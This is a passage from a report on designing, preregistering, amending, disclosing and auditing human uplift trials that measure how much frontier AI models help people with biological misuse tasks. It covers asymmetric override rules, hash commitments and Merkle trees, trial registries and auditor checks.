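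The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% succeeded with the models and 5% without them. This fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk they expected, raising their median forecast for an outbreak to 0.7%. Answers like these could help a developer justify a margin before its next trial. Righetti urged companies to decide in advance which results would trigger stronger safeguards, and to build those safeguards before they need them. His own trial took eight weeks and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models during that time.

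## When a registered plan may be changed or overridden

A trial can take so long that a developer that follows its registered plan exactly gets a precise result about a model few people still use. METR notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Kelly and colleagues, whose guidelines require preregistration, acknowledge that AI systems change faster than traditional experiments can run.

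### How a trial drifts from its plan

One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was preparing a cybersecurity study when the model began refusing many more requests. The developer had updated the model without changing its name, and the researchers could no longer access the earlier version. The expert said that a team that missed such an update during a three-month study would be comparing "apples and oranges".

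If everyone in the model arm switches to a successor model on the same day, the comparison between arms is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. Suppose participants join in batches and 20% succeed without a model. The original model raises this to 28% and the successor raises it to 60%, but only the last quarter of the model arm receives the successor. The model arm then averages 36%, a risk ratio of 1.8. That looks acceptable with a margin of 2, although the model now on sale triples the success rate.

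The control arm can also change during a study if participants secretly use a chatbot. Another expert expected more cheating than in drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug. If the model truly doubles success from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the control arm uses an equally good chatbot, the measured ratio falls from 2 to 1.6. The experts suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants could admit cheating without penalty. Rewarding success makes participants more like determined attackers, but it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat.

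A trial measures how much a model helps users now, but a safety team often wants to know how much it will help once users have had a few years to learn to use such tools. Amending the plan cannot close that gap, so a developer should set an expiry date for its verdict.

### What the researchers knew when they changed the plan

These problems justify some changes to a registered plan. How much readers should trust a change depends mainly on what the people who made it had already seen.

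| Stage | What the researchers know | What they may reasonably change | What they should publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before data collection | Pilot results | Anything | The old and new plans, with dates |
| After data collection starts, before anyone compares the arms | At most, results without arm labels | The analysis and, for a good reason, the design | A dated amendment and, where possible, results under both versions |
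| After unblinding | Which arm did better | Nothing that determines the registered verdict | The registered analysis first, then any post hoc analysis |

The Center for Open Science sorts changes in a similar way, but it lets researchers register a new plan only before they calculate any summary statistics. Drug trials are more permissive, because analysts can still change their plan after a blind review. The E9 guideline, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, does call for formal records of when they finished the plan and when they learnt which arm each participant was in.

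This allowance is statistically sound because, if a model has no effect, the arm labels are random with respect to the results, and analysts can't tell from the unlabelled results which arm will come out ahead. They can therefore choose a test after studying those results without raising the risk of a false alarm, provided the test takes the random assignment into account.

That argument covers tests for *any* uplift but doesn't fully cover tests against a margin, because the effect of a model that doubles success can be partly detected even in unlabelled results. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline, makes a related point about trials whose researchers revise the sample size without knowing which arm each result came from. Conventional methods can still work when the trial aims to show a difference, but they may produce too many errors when it aims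 to show that one treatment is no worse than another.

A developer could also exploit a change made while it is still blinded. If it saw few successes overall, it could make the task so easy that most of the control arm would pass, and the ratio of the treatment arm's success rate to the control arm's could then never reach 2. Changes to the primary outcome therefore need outside agreement even before unblinding.

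Blinding is also harder to maintain in an uplift trial, because a supervisor can see the model arm doing better. The FDA draft strongly recommends that participants, investigators and sponsors not see running totals for each arm, even when everyone knows who is getting which treatment. A change a supervisor proposes in week three may deserve more suspicion than one an isolated statistician makes after the last session.

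Lakens describes five situations that can justify a departure in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024). An uplift trial could run into all of them:

- an unforeseen event, such as the developer withdrawing the model halfway through
- an error in the plan, such as a pass mark that nobody could reach
- missing information, such as no instruction for participants whose accounts stop working
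- an untested assumption that proves false, such as a statistical test that needs more successes than the trial produced
- a supporting hypothesis that fails, such as the belief that an "internet only" arm would have no AI help

Lakens argues that departing from a registered plan can make a test more or less severe, and can make the conclusion more valid. Rubin (2025) objects that researchers who change a plan because of what they find in their data raise the test's error rate by an unknown amount, since nobody knows what they would have changed had the data been different. A registered test that allows such changes would then be no easier to evaluate than an unregistered one.

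Rubin's objection is strong for changes made after unblinding and much weaker for changes made before it. It also supports publishing the result of the original analysis, which keeps its known error rate whatever other analyses the researchers add. Many researchers don't meet even the basic requirement of disclosing their changes. Willroth and Atherton report in *Best Laid Plans* that psychologists rarely follow a registered plan perfectly, and either leave most departures unreported or report them unsystematically.

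### Planning for change

Researchers can avoid some amendments by writing the possible changes into the plan. In an *adaptive design*, they specify before the trial which features they may change, when they will examine the accumulating data, and what rule they expect to follow. The FDA draft's definition excludes unplanned changes and changes based entirely on information from outside the trial.

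The 2025 wet-lab trial shows where an adaptive design might help. Its researchers planned for about 30% of all participants to complete the core tasks, but only 6% did. If participants had joined in batches, an early count without arm labels would have revealed the low completion rate, and the team could have recruited more people under a registered rule. But an adaptive design is little use when everyone enrols before the first results arrive, as happens in a trial that runs over a single summer.

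Adaptation can also cause statistical errors. If researchers adjust the sample size based on the effect seen so far, and then analyse the trial as if they hadn't, they can more than double the risk of a false positive. If they test several treatments and continue with the one that looks best, they will overestimate its effect on average. An uplift team that continued with the most helpful of three models would therefore tend to err towards caution by overestimating the danger, while a team that continued with the least helpful would tend to underestimate it.

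Drug companies have objected that the draft ICH E20 guideline seems to require more justification for an adaptive design than for a fixed one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Uplift researchers have a stronger reason to adapt than most drug companies do, because they can be almost certain that new models will appear.

A *master protocol* is one standing plan under which researchers test a series of products. In the British RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments, for example, doctors added new drugs and dropped others while the trial continued. METR suggests something similar for AI, a "continuous" trial that recruits new participants as developers release new models. A standing plan for uplift might work like this:

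1. An outside body approves the tasks, scoring rubric, estimand, margin, decision rule and safeguards for each verdict.
2. New participants join every month. The researchers assign them at random to the internet alone, an older reference model or the newest model.
3. Before a model enters the trial, its developer registers a short entry with the exact version, settings and number of participants.
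4. Analysts compare each model only with control participants who joined in the same months, so that improvements in search engines or in users' skill affect both arms.
5. A task leaves the trial when the control arm's success rate passes a limit set in the plan.
6. Until a model has a verdict, it keeps the stronger safeguards.

The reference model would show whether the trial is still sensitive enough to detect help, and would link results from different years. The main drawback is the number of participants required. Ruling out a doubling takes at least 100 people in each arm under favourable assumptions, so testing one new model would take about 300, twice as many as the wet-lab trial had. METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, with automated tests in between, and only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release. This excludes models that anyone can download.

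### Changing the analysis or overriding the verdict

A developer may disagree with the verdict even when the trial goes to plan. It can then either change the analysis until the verdict changes, or report the verdict reached under the registered plan and explain why it will act differently.

Openly overriding a decision rule is more honest than changing the analysis to avoid it. Suppose the registered analysis leaves a model "undetermined", and the developer believes the model is harmless. If the developer excludes a few successful participants from the model arm and reports "ruled out", readers see a reassuring result and may never learn of the disagreement. If it writes "our rule requires stronger safeguards, and we are releasing without them for these reasons", readers can judge the reasons. A plan should therefore have separate procedures for amendments, which change how analysts calculate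 the result, and for overrides, which change what the developer does about it.

An override rule could let the developer depart from its decision rule towards caution whenever it liked, as long as it gave its reasons. To depart towards release, the developer would need approval from an outside body with no stake in the product.

The direction of an override matters, as the earlier figures for a 110-person trial show. With a margin of 2, a model that exactly doubles success has a 5% chance of a wrong "ruled out" result and a 90% chance of an "undetermined" one. If the developer overrides the plan to justify lighter safeguards after one in five undetermined results, the chance of wrongly clearing this model rises from 5% to 23%. If it instead adds safeguards after one in five "ruled out" results, the chance falls to 4%.

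Drug trials have similar asymmetries. Under E9, researchers generally need less evidence to stop a trial because a drug seems harmful than to stop it because the drug works. The FDA draft also recommends letting sponsors ignore their rules for abandoning an unpromising trial, provided that this can't increase the risk of falsely claiming that the drug works. In uplift studies, the corresponding error is falsely claiming that a model is safe, and extra caution can't make that more likely.

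### A faulty task, a new model and an outside warning

Suppose a team discovers after unblinding that the instructions for one step of a task were wrong, so hardly anyone in either arm could finish. E9 warns that flaws like this make a trial more likely to find no difference. If the verdict was "ruled out", the developer could set it aside without asking anyone and treat the model as undetermined.

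If the verdict was "crossed", the developer might report a different flaw, perhaps that graders had rewarded the model's polished writing. The developer may be right, but it would need approval before relaxing any safeguards. The outside body should ask whether the developer would have looked as hard for flaws in a result it liked. A team that finds a fault before unblinding can amend the plan, and Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting results under both the original and the revised measure. The wet-lab team reported only the results under the revised measure after lowering its threshold for virus production.

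If the developer releases a new model during the study, the verdict should cover only the version that participants used. That verdict is easier to establish if the developer keeps that version available throughout. The successor has no verdict, so it keeps the stronger safeguards. The researchers could add an arm for it, which METR considers straightforward once they have recruited participants, since most of a trial's costs are fixed. But dividing the same participants among more arms makes each comparison less precise.

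A developer might prefer to extend an old model's clearance to a new one because the two score similarly on automated tests. Doing so departs from the plan in favour of release, so it would need approval, though an outside body could readily agree for a minor update. The plan should define "minor update" in advance, because otherwise the developer could call almost any new model one.

If a government laboratory reports that a similar model helped its testers far more than expected, the developer could tighten its safeguards the same day and let the trial continue. Similarly, the FDA can withdraw an agreement on a trial's design when a new safety concern emerges. The developer should still publish the registered verdict, even if it is reassuring. It could not use reassuring outside evidence, such as a rival's trial that found no uplift, to relax the safeguards without approval.

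The asymmetric rule gives a clear answer in each case, but the second case shows that the answer depends heavily on definitions. Some changes are also not obviously stricter or looser. For example, a developer might replace a filter that blocks most virology questions with closer monitoring of users, and call this more cautious. Requiring approval for any change that isn't plainly stricter would be safer.

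### What needless caution costs

Stronger safeguards can block a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker. In the 110-person trial, a model that gives no help has only a 55% chance of passing. If the developer overrode one in five of those passes, the chance would fall to 44%. Safeguards could also accumulate, because the developer can add them freely but may need permission to remove them.

An expiry date would limit the damage from a cautious override. The override could lapse after six months unless the developer renewed it with fresh reasons. If it lapsed, the model would return to the treatment its registered verdict allows, so the developer would need no further approval.

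A developer that expects trouble getting approval can also game the rule. It can avoid needing approval by registering a margin of 5, an insensitive task or a decision rule that treats "undetermined" as permission to release. It could also skip the trial. To prevent both, the outside body would have to approve the decision rule at the start, and a model with no trial would have to count as undetermined.

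No such body now has general authority over uplift trials. The nearest model in medicine is the independent data monitoring committee, which reviews a trial's interim results. Under E9, these committees should have written procedures and keep minutes that others can inspect afterwards. An uplift committee would also need biosecurity or cybersecurity specialists, and would have to reply within days to be useful to a developer preparing a release.

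### The case for judgement

Some people would give the decision rule much less authority. A trial covers one task, one group of users and one moment, and the people deciding on a release may also have red-team reports, automated tests and intelligence about real attackers. METR describes trial results as possibly "first among equals" but warns against relying on them alone. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs.

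Drug regulators leave room for judgement too. The FDA draft says that deciding whether to abandon a trial is seldom algorithmic, because side effects and other outcomes also matter. It advises sponsors to list in advance the factors that might lead them to depart from a rule. The journal editors Hardwicke and Vazire similarly argue in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* that departing from a research plan can be much better than sticking to it.

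Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 supports this view. A rule based on the uplift estimate alone would have cleared the model, while an asymmetric rule would have allowed the stronger safeguards that Anthropic chose.

Cases are harder when good judgement favours release. A small trial might leave a model's risk undetermined while every other test suggests that the model is harmless, and a delay could hold up useful medical research. The developer's staff may well understand the evidence better than any outsider. But they work for the company that profits from the release, and readers can't tell how much that influenced them.

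Sending undetermined trials to an outside body for approval would take time, and there would be many of them, because trials of ordinary size often end that way. Developers could ask for approval less often by running larger trials.

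## Committing to a plan without publishing hazardous or proprietary details

An outside body must see a plan to approve it or to check later that the developer followed it. But parts of an uplift trial's plan may be dangerous to publish, and other parts may be commercially valuable. Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift results often omit important details of method because of safety concerns. The experts they interviewed asked how much detail each audience needs, rather than treating disclosure as a choice between openness and secrecy. They suggested *tiered access*, in which the public learns enough to interpret the result and a small group of vetted readers can see the rest.

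### Which details are sensitive

| Field | Could it help an attacker? | Could it help a competitor? | Who could see it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task content | Yes, if it describes a workable route or its hardest step | Slightly | Vetted readers only; the public gets a general description |
| Scoring rubric | Yes, if it lists the mistakes that ruin an attempt | Slightly | Vetted readers only |
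| Model version | No | Yes, before release | The public, at release |
| Planned release date | No | Yes | The public, at release |
| Sample size | No | No | The public, before the trial |
| Statistical test | No | No | The public, before the trial |
| Margin | Hardly | Hardly | Disputed |

The rubric can be as hazardous as the task, because an attacker could use it to check his own work. The rubric for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 trial, for example, listed 18 critical failures. Researchers can avoid having to keep some of these details secret by choosing a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Active Site did this in its wet-lab trial and published the outcomes, sample size, tests and success criteria.

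Commercial details usually need to stay secret only until the model is released. Before then, fields that are harmless individually can reveal something in combination. An entry that names an unreleased model and gives the start date and length of its trial would let a competitor estimate the launch date.

Anthropic has published thresholds as numerical margins alongside its results, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe theirs in words. A margin contains no instructions for an attacker, and publishing it before the trial lets biosecurity specialists object while the developer can still change it. US clinical trial rules require sponsors that test for non-inferiority or equivalence to publicly report the margin and the power calculation with their results, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

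A developer has good reason to hide the margin until grading ends, because graders who know it might score towards it, but that reason does not apply afterwards. Keeping the margin from the public would not stop the developer's own engineers from tuning a model to land just below it, since they can learn it anyway. The developer is more likely to worry about a headline saying that it would accept a doubling of attackers' success. That would be embarrassing, but how large an increase the developer would accept is the judgement that outsiders have most reason to examine.

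### Annexes, embargoes and deposits

The simplest arrangement is a public plan with a confidential annex. Similarly, clinical trial sponsors may redact trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the protocol and analysis plan they submit with their results, unless the rules require the same information elsewhere. A developer running an uplift study could publish everything except the task and rubric. But it would decide for itself what counts as sensitive, and it could rewrite the annex partway through the study without anyone noticing.

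A registry can instead hold the secret part under an *embargo*, which keeps it private for a time. The American Economic Association's registry gives every trial a number and lets researchers hide some fields until the trial is complete. AEA RCT Registry's *FAQs* explain that this prevents participants from reading the plan and changing their answers. J-PAL's *Trial registration* adds that the analysis plan can stay hidden for the same period. The registry keeps every version, so after the embargo readers can compare the plan with earlier versions.

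Researchers largely decide when the embargo ends. When a trial reaches its registered end date, the registry automatically emails them to ask that they publish the hidden fields, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *AEA RCT Registry*. The AEA RCT Registry change log for one trial shows that its team made a hidden analysis plan public in November 2025. The registry also accepts confidential documents that it will never share without the researchers' permission, so a developer with an awkward result could keep its plan private permanently.

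The Open Science Framework (OSF), another registry, is stricter about eventual publication. Researchers can't delete a registration, and *Important Update to Registrations on OSF*, a 2015 notice to users, says that the title, description, creation date and contributors stay visible during an embargo. Embargoes could then last up to one year. Charles University now gives the limit as four years, after which OSF publishes the plan. An embargo therefore suits commercial secrets better than hazardous ones, because a release date doesn't need to stay secret for four years, while a dangerous task may never be safe to publish.

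If a plan contains hazardous details, the developer could deposit it with a government institute or another trusted third party. A custodian with the right expertise could read the plan before the trial and reject it if it had no usable decision rule, which a registry that only stores files would not do. Paskov and colleagues report a related suggestion from one expert, who wanted advisory boards of scientific and security specialists to review which details of a study are too dangerous to share.

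The custodian has to be competent, independent and secure. A collection of plans for the most sensitive trials would attract spies, and one break-in could expose many plans. A company may not want to give its secrets to a foreign government, or to an institute that also tests its models. Without a cryptographic commitment, the public would also have to trust the custodian's word that nobody had replaced a deposited plan.

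### Fixing a secret document with a hash

A *hash function* is a program that turns a file of any length into a short code, called its *hash*. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the file, or find two files with the same code. A developer can use one to commit to a secret plan:

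1. It finishes the plan and saves it as a file.
2. It generates a long random number, for example one of 256 binary digits, and keeps it secret.
3. It joins the random number to the file and runs both through the hash function. The widely used SHA-256 produces a code of 64 characters.
4. It publishes the code before the first participant starts, through an independent service that records the date.
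5. It stores the file and the random number without altering either.
6. After the trial, it gives both to an auditor, who repeats step 3 and checks that the code matches the published one.

In symbols, if *D* is the document, *r* the random number and *H* the hash function, the published code is

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *D*)

where ‖ means that the first item is followed directly by the second.

The random number stops readers from finding the hashed text by trial and error. If the developer hashed only the text "2.8-fold", a reader could hash "1.0-fold", "1.1-fold" and so on up to "10.0-fold", and one of those 91 codes would match. A longer entry is little safer if its wording is predictable. A standard sentence with 91 possible margins, three confidence levels and any sample size from 20 to 1,000 has about 268,000 versions, which a laptop could test in about a second. With the random number included,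 the reader would also have to guess which of roughly 10⁷⁷ possible numbers the developer drew.

The developer should announce the length of the random number when it publishes the code. Otherwise it could later move the boundary between the number and the document. For example, if the random number ended in 1 and the document read "2.8-fold", the developer could claim that the 1 belonged to the document, which would then read "12.8-fold", and the code would still match.

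*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a different use of hashing, for tests whose correct answers are dangerous. Experts write questions and hash each answer together with its question. The person who assembles the test never sees the answers in readable form, and an AI developer can confirm an answer only if it already has it. Because the questions are public, an outsider can still try likely answers, so the scheme uses a deliberately slow hash function to make each guess take more computation. The scheme could protect rubric items with one exact answer, but not a judgement such as whether a plan is realistic.

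### Dates and broken hash functions

The date in step 4 needs to come from an outside party, since a developer could backdate a page on its own website. An independent timestamp shows that the plan existed no later than a certain moment. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) also shows how to prove that a document is no older than a certain moment. An outside party supplies a fresh random number, and the document's owner adds it to the document before hashing. This second proof is useful for a list of weapons, which goes out of date, but less useful for a trial plan, where readers mainly worry that the developer wrote it too late.

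A timestamp doesn't show when the trial began, so a developer could run the trial, look at the results and then commit to a plan. The developer could rule this out by assigning participants with a random string published after the timestamp by a public beacon like the one the wet-lab team used. Nobody could then have joined an arm of that trial before the plan existed.

The commitment is also only as secure as the hash function. Philippe and colleagues point out that researchers have made two different PDF files with the same code under SHA-1, an older function. A developer that could do this might write one plan with a margin of 2 and another with a margin of 5, publish their shared code, and later reveal whichever plan it preferred. For a sound function with a 256-bit code, finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several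 functions, so that the commitment stays secure as long as at least one of them does, and committing again with a new combination if doubts arise.

Mistakes in how the cryptography is used may be a bigger danger than mathematical attacks on it. A 2016 paper by two doctors proposed timestamping clinical trial protocols with the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. Irving and Holden's *RETRACTION* (2017) withdrew the paper because the method was unreliable. Himmelstein, in *The most interesting case of scientific irreproducibility?*, notes that neither of the paper's first two reviewers had examined the cryptography. A developer should have a specialist check its procedure before the trial, while it can still fix mistakes.

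Anthropic already uses hashes to commit to documents it can't yet publish. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published 15 hashes of documents about software flaws that the model had found, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They couldn't safely describe most of the flaws until the affected organisations had fixed them. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic could commit to the thresholds for its next uplift trial in the same way with almost no extra work.

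### Opening one field at a time

With a single hash of the whole plan, the developer can only reveal everything or nothing. A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, lets the developer reveal one field and keep the others secret. Suppose the plan has eight fields, the seven in the earlier table plus the safeguards that follow each verdict. The developer hashes each field together with its own random number to get eight codes. It joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair to get four codes, then repeats the process to get two and finally one. It publishes only this top code.

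To open the margin, which is field 7, the developer hands over the text of that field, its random number and three codes: the one for field 8, the joint code for fields 5 and 6, and the joint code for fields 1 to 4. Anyone can then calculate

*c*₇ = *H*(*r*₇ ‖ margin)

*c*₇₋₈ = *H*(*c*₇ ‖ *c*₈)

*c*₅₋₈ = *H*(*c*₅₋₆ ‖ *c*₇₋₈)

top code = *H*(*c*₁₋₄ ‖ *c*₅₋₈)

and compare the last line with the published code. If they match, the margin was part of the original plan, and the reader has learnt nothing about the task or the rubric. A plan with about 1,000 fields would need only ten extra codes instead of three. Each field needs its own random number because, if they shared one, opening the margin would reveal it. Readers could then test guesses about the safeguards in field 8, whose code the developer has just handed over.

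Philippe and colleagues designed their tree for a possible agreement on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a full list of sites at the start, and North Korea feared handing over a list of targets. Under their proposal, North Korea would publish one code for the complete list, then open the sites one by one as inspections and negotiations progressed.

Their design also shows how a commitment can prove that something is missing. They divide the country into 151,200 grid points and give each its own place in the tree, although they expect only 100 to 200 sites. Each place holds either a description of a site or a statement that there is none, so inspectors can ask about any location. A standard template could do the same for uplift plans. If every plan had one place for the margin and one for rules on stopping early, a developer that left the second blank couldn't later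 produce a stopping rule. It also couldn't hide two margins in different parts of the document and reveal the convenient one.

Fields can also have layers. In the nuclear scheme, the first layer gives the type of site, its location, and the hash of a second layer that lists the weapons there. A developer running an uplift study could tell the public that its rubric has 40 items worth 100 points, and show the items only to the auditor.

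### Several plans, or none

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their codes prove nothing about what the files contain, and that the files "could be empty". A matching code shows that a document hasn't changed, but not that the document is any good or that it is the only one.

Suppose the developer of the 110-person trial commits to four plans that differ only in their margins (2, 3, 4 and 5). The trial's upper bound is 3.4. The developer opens the plan with a margin of 4, announces that it has ruled out a worrying uplift, and never mentions the other three. The code matches and the timestamp is genuine, but the developer has still chosen its margin after seeing the result. It could do the same with primary outcomes or statistical tests. If it dislikes every possible verdict, it can leave all four plans unopened and let people forget the trial.

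The main remedy is a public, numbered list of all uplift trials, with one plan for each. Before recruiting anyone, the developer would obtain a number and publish its own name, the capability threshold, the top code, the expected end date and a deadline for opening the plan. A developer with four plans would then need four numbers, and if it reported only one trial, readers would ask what happened to the other three. The developer's name has to be public so that readers can count its unopened plans.

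A list of trials also lets researchers measure how many results go unreported. *BITSS AM 2026 slides* (2026) describe a project that records the hypotheses in the economics registry and checks how many have available results eight or nine years later. It also tests whether researchers fail to report the missing results because they are unaware of them, uninterested or short of resources. Nobody could do this for uplift trials today because no complete list of them exists.

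The list also needs protection against undetected changes. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each new commitment carry a digital signature and include the hash of the previous signed one. Removing or altering an old entry would then break every later link, and the signature would stop the developer from denying that it made an entry. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies similar chains to individual warheads, giving each a "passport" that records its movements and changes of status. Amendments to an uplift plan could form a similar chain, so that an auditor could see every version in order.

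None of this reveals a trial that the developer never listed. Under the nuclear proposal, the United States could challenge a suspected undeclared site by supplying its coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether the site was in its original declaration. If it wasn't, inspectors would visit. Satellites can't detect an uplift trial, but most large trials involve dozens of outside participants and several graders. The developer could print the trial's number on every consent form and grading contract, and anyone who noticed a missing number could report it. Small pilots that a company runs with its own staff would remain easy to hide.

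Outside researchers may also be unable to discuss or publish their results freely. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that contracts can guarantee the right to publish, but researchers who depend on a developer may have little power to insist on it. The US clinical trial registry requires a statement of whether any agreement restricts an outside investigator from discussing or publishing the results. The list of uplift trials could require the same statement.

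### A deadline for disclosure

The rules for medical devices show why hidden plans need a fixed deadline for release. Unless the sponsor asks for earlier publication, the US registry hides a trial's details until the FDA approves or clears the device, which may never happen. The public entry *Trial of device that is not approved or cleared* (2019), for example, gives an identifying number and the date of first posting, 6 December 2019, but the registry has blacked out even the sponsor's name.

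The registry publishes the hidden details within 30 days of the device's approval or clearance, so it may never publish them if the device fails. Another stub with the same title, *Trial of device that is not approved or cleared*, dates from May 2009 or earlier, and its details were still hidden in May 2026. Readers can't tell whether that trial found a danger, found nothing or never began.

Newer rules close much of this gap for trials completed since January 2017. The usual 12-month deadline for results now also covers unapproved devices, and sponsors must supply the hidden registration details for publication with the results. A company still developing its product can delay this by filing a certificate, but generally for no more than two years from the filing, so the public may wait almost three years after the trial.

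Three years would cover several generations of AI models. A developer could instead show an auditor the whole plan before releasing the model, and publish everything except the hazardous fields on the day of release. The developer controls the release date, so a fixed deadline, perhaps six months after the planned end of the trial, should apply if it cancels or postpones the release.

Some fields will have to stay secret after the deadline. The device rules suggest a way to handle these exceptions openly. In extraordinary circumstances, a sponsor can ask for a waiver on grounds of public health or national security. If the government grants one, it notes the waiver in the trial's public record and explains why to Congress in writing within 30 days. Similarly, an outside body could approve each secret field in an uplift plan, and the public list could show which fields it let the developer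 withhold.

No law now penalises a developer that misses such a deadline, so the decision rule has to include a penalty. Until the developer opens its plan to the auditor, the trial could count as "undetermined" and the model would keep its stronger safeguards. The same would apply if the developer said it had lost the random number, so it would have a good reason to leave a copy with a custodian.

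## What an auditor could check

After a developer discloses its plan, someone still has to compare it with what happened, and most of that work is clerical. An auditor could run eight checks using the registered plan, the trial's records and the developer's published verdict.

| Check | Records needed | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The plan predates the data | An independent timestamp and the first participant's login | A plan written around the results |
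| All registered trials are accounted for | The public list of trials and a report on each | An unwelcome trial that the developer dropped |
| The tested model is the one named | Server logs with the version, settings and state of the safeguards | A trial of a weaker or more restricted model than the verdict covers |
| The sample and exclusions match | The assignment list, attendance records and a dated reason for each exclusion | Participants removed because of how they performed |
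| The code reproduces the primary result | Raw scores, arm labels and the analysis code | A coding error, or a switched outcome or test |
| Every amendment is dated against unblinding | The plan's version history and the access log for the arm labels | A change by someone who knew which arm was ahead |
| The verdict follows from the rule | The registered margin and confidence level, and the reproduced result | "Undetermined" reported as "ruled out" |
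| The safeguards follow from the verdict | The registered action for each verdict and the released model's settings | A verdict that the developer ignored |

In the 110-person trial, 22 of 55 people succeeded with the model and 11 of 55 without it. Suppose the developer registered a margin of 2, then reports 19 successes among 52 people with the model, calls the uplift non-significant (p = 0.06) and says it has ruled out a doubling. A reader of the report would have no reason to suspect the counts, but the auditor's assignment list has 55 people in the model arm. The three missing people all succeeded, and the developer dropped them for having laboratory experience, which the plan didn't list as a reason for exclusion. The claim about doubling is wrong with or without them, because the upper bound is about 3.1 without them and 3.4 with them, and both results are "undetermined" under the rule.

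An auditor can check the grading by having outside experts regrade a random sample of the plans. If someone altered five of the 110 scores, a sample of ten plans has a 38% chance of including at least one altered score, and a sample of 30 has an 80% chance. The auditor should draw the sample only after the developer has handed over the scores, so that nobody can know which ones will be regraded while they can still change them.

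Checking the model is harder, since developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The auditor would need the developer's server logs, or hashes of the files that store the model's parameters, taken during the trial and again at release. If there is a mismatch, the developer may have kept training the model, which isn't necessarily cheating, but the verdict then doesn't cover the released version.

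### Auditing from a system card

Someone who has only a system card can check much less. She can check whether the reported number crosses the reported threshold, and whether the company announced the safeguards its policy requires. She has to take the company's word for the exclusions, the amendments and the date of the threshold, and she can't count the trials the card leaves out.

An auditor may not be able to tell what a reported number means. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Readers can interpret those results because they can usually look at example questions. For the other kinds of test, Epoch AI judged that the model cards gave too little information for readers to tell what the measured performance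 corresponds to. Kelly and colleagues point out that STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, explicitly excludes randomised trials with people.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure.

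Her objection is weaker for uplift trials. Researchers there know how to compare two arms and put an interval around the difference, and a developer could make the result a falsifiable claim by adding a margin, but the written decision rule is usually missing.

### Disclosure, sharing, verification and repeatability

Kelly and colleagues propose four levels of openness and argue that researchers should make stronger causal claims only as their work becomes easier to verify.

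At the lowest level, *disclosure*, researchers report whether and how they registered a plan, shared their data and so on. At the next level, *sharing*, they deposit the plan, data and code where other people can access them. At the highest level, *verification*, an independent party such as a journal or an auditor confirms that what was disclosed and shared is complete and true, for instance that the code runs and that the registration is dated before data collection. Each level builds on the one before.

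The highest level, *repeatability*, covers three separate tests:

- *Reproducibility*: other people run the same analysis on the same data and get the same result.
- *Robustness*: they analyse the same data in other defensible ways and reach the same conclusion.
- *Replicability*: they run a new trial with new participants and find the same thing.

Kelly and colleagues report that results on these three tests are nearly uncorrelated in practice, so passing one is almost no evidence of passing the others. They also report that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the original size.

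The eight checks would bring an uplift trial to the level of verification and test its reproducibility, but they would not show whether another team would find the same uplift. A trial could therefore pass a full audit and still give a poor estimate of the danger.

Misuse trials don't fit neatly into these levels. A developer can't put a dangerous rubric in a public archive, so under a strict reading its trial would stay at the disclosure level no matter how thoroughly an auditor had examined the files. It would be more sensible to count a vetted auditor's confidential access as sharing, provided that the public can see which items the developer withheld.

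The guidelines behind the ladder provide part of a decision rule. Researchers should record the registry's address and date, keep a public version history, justify departures from the plan as they happen, and set a threshold for practical significance before the analysis. But the registration guideline does not cover what anyone will do once a result crosses that threshold. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their framework improves research.

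### Running the checks on the Active Site trial

The 2025 wet-lab trial shows how far outsiders can get with public records.

| Check | What anyone can do now | What needs private records |
|---|---|---|
| Plan predates the data | Compare the two registry entries with the start date, 26 June 2025 | Proof that the files on the team's website are the original ones |
| All trials accounted for | Very little | The team's full list of registrations and pilots |
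| Model is the one named | Read which models participants had, and from which day | Chat records and the AI companies' logs |
| Sample and exclusions | Follow all 153 people through the flow diagram | Attendance logs and the assignment list |
| Code reproduces the result | Read the code and recalculate the primary p-value | Participant-level data for the pooled analysis |
| Amendments dated | Compare the registration, analysis plan and paper | The ethics board's approvals and the unblinding log |
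| Verdict follows from the rule | Nothing, because there was no decision rule | None would help |
| Safeguards follow from the verdict | Nothing, because no release depended on the trial | None would help |

Anyone can quickly reproduce the primary result's p-value by entering the published counts into a one-sided Fisher's exact test. The pooled Bayesian analysis models each participant's skill, so reproducing it requires participant-level data. Hong and colleagues published their code with instructions for rerunning it, but their data statement lists only the registration appendix and the analysis plan.

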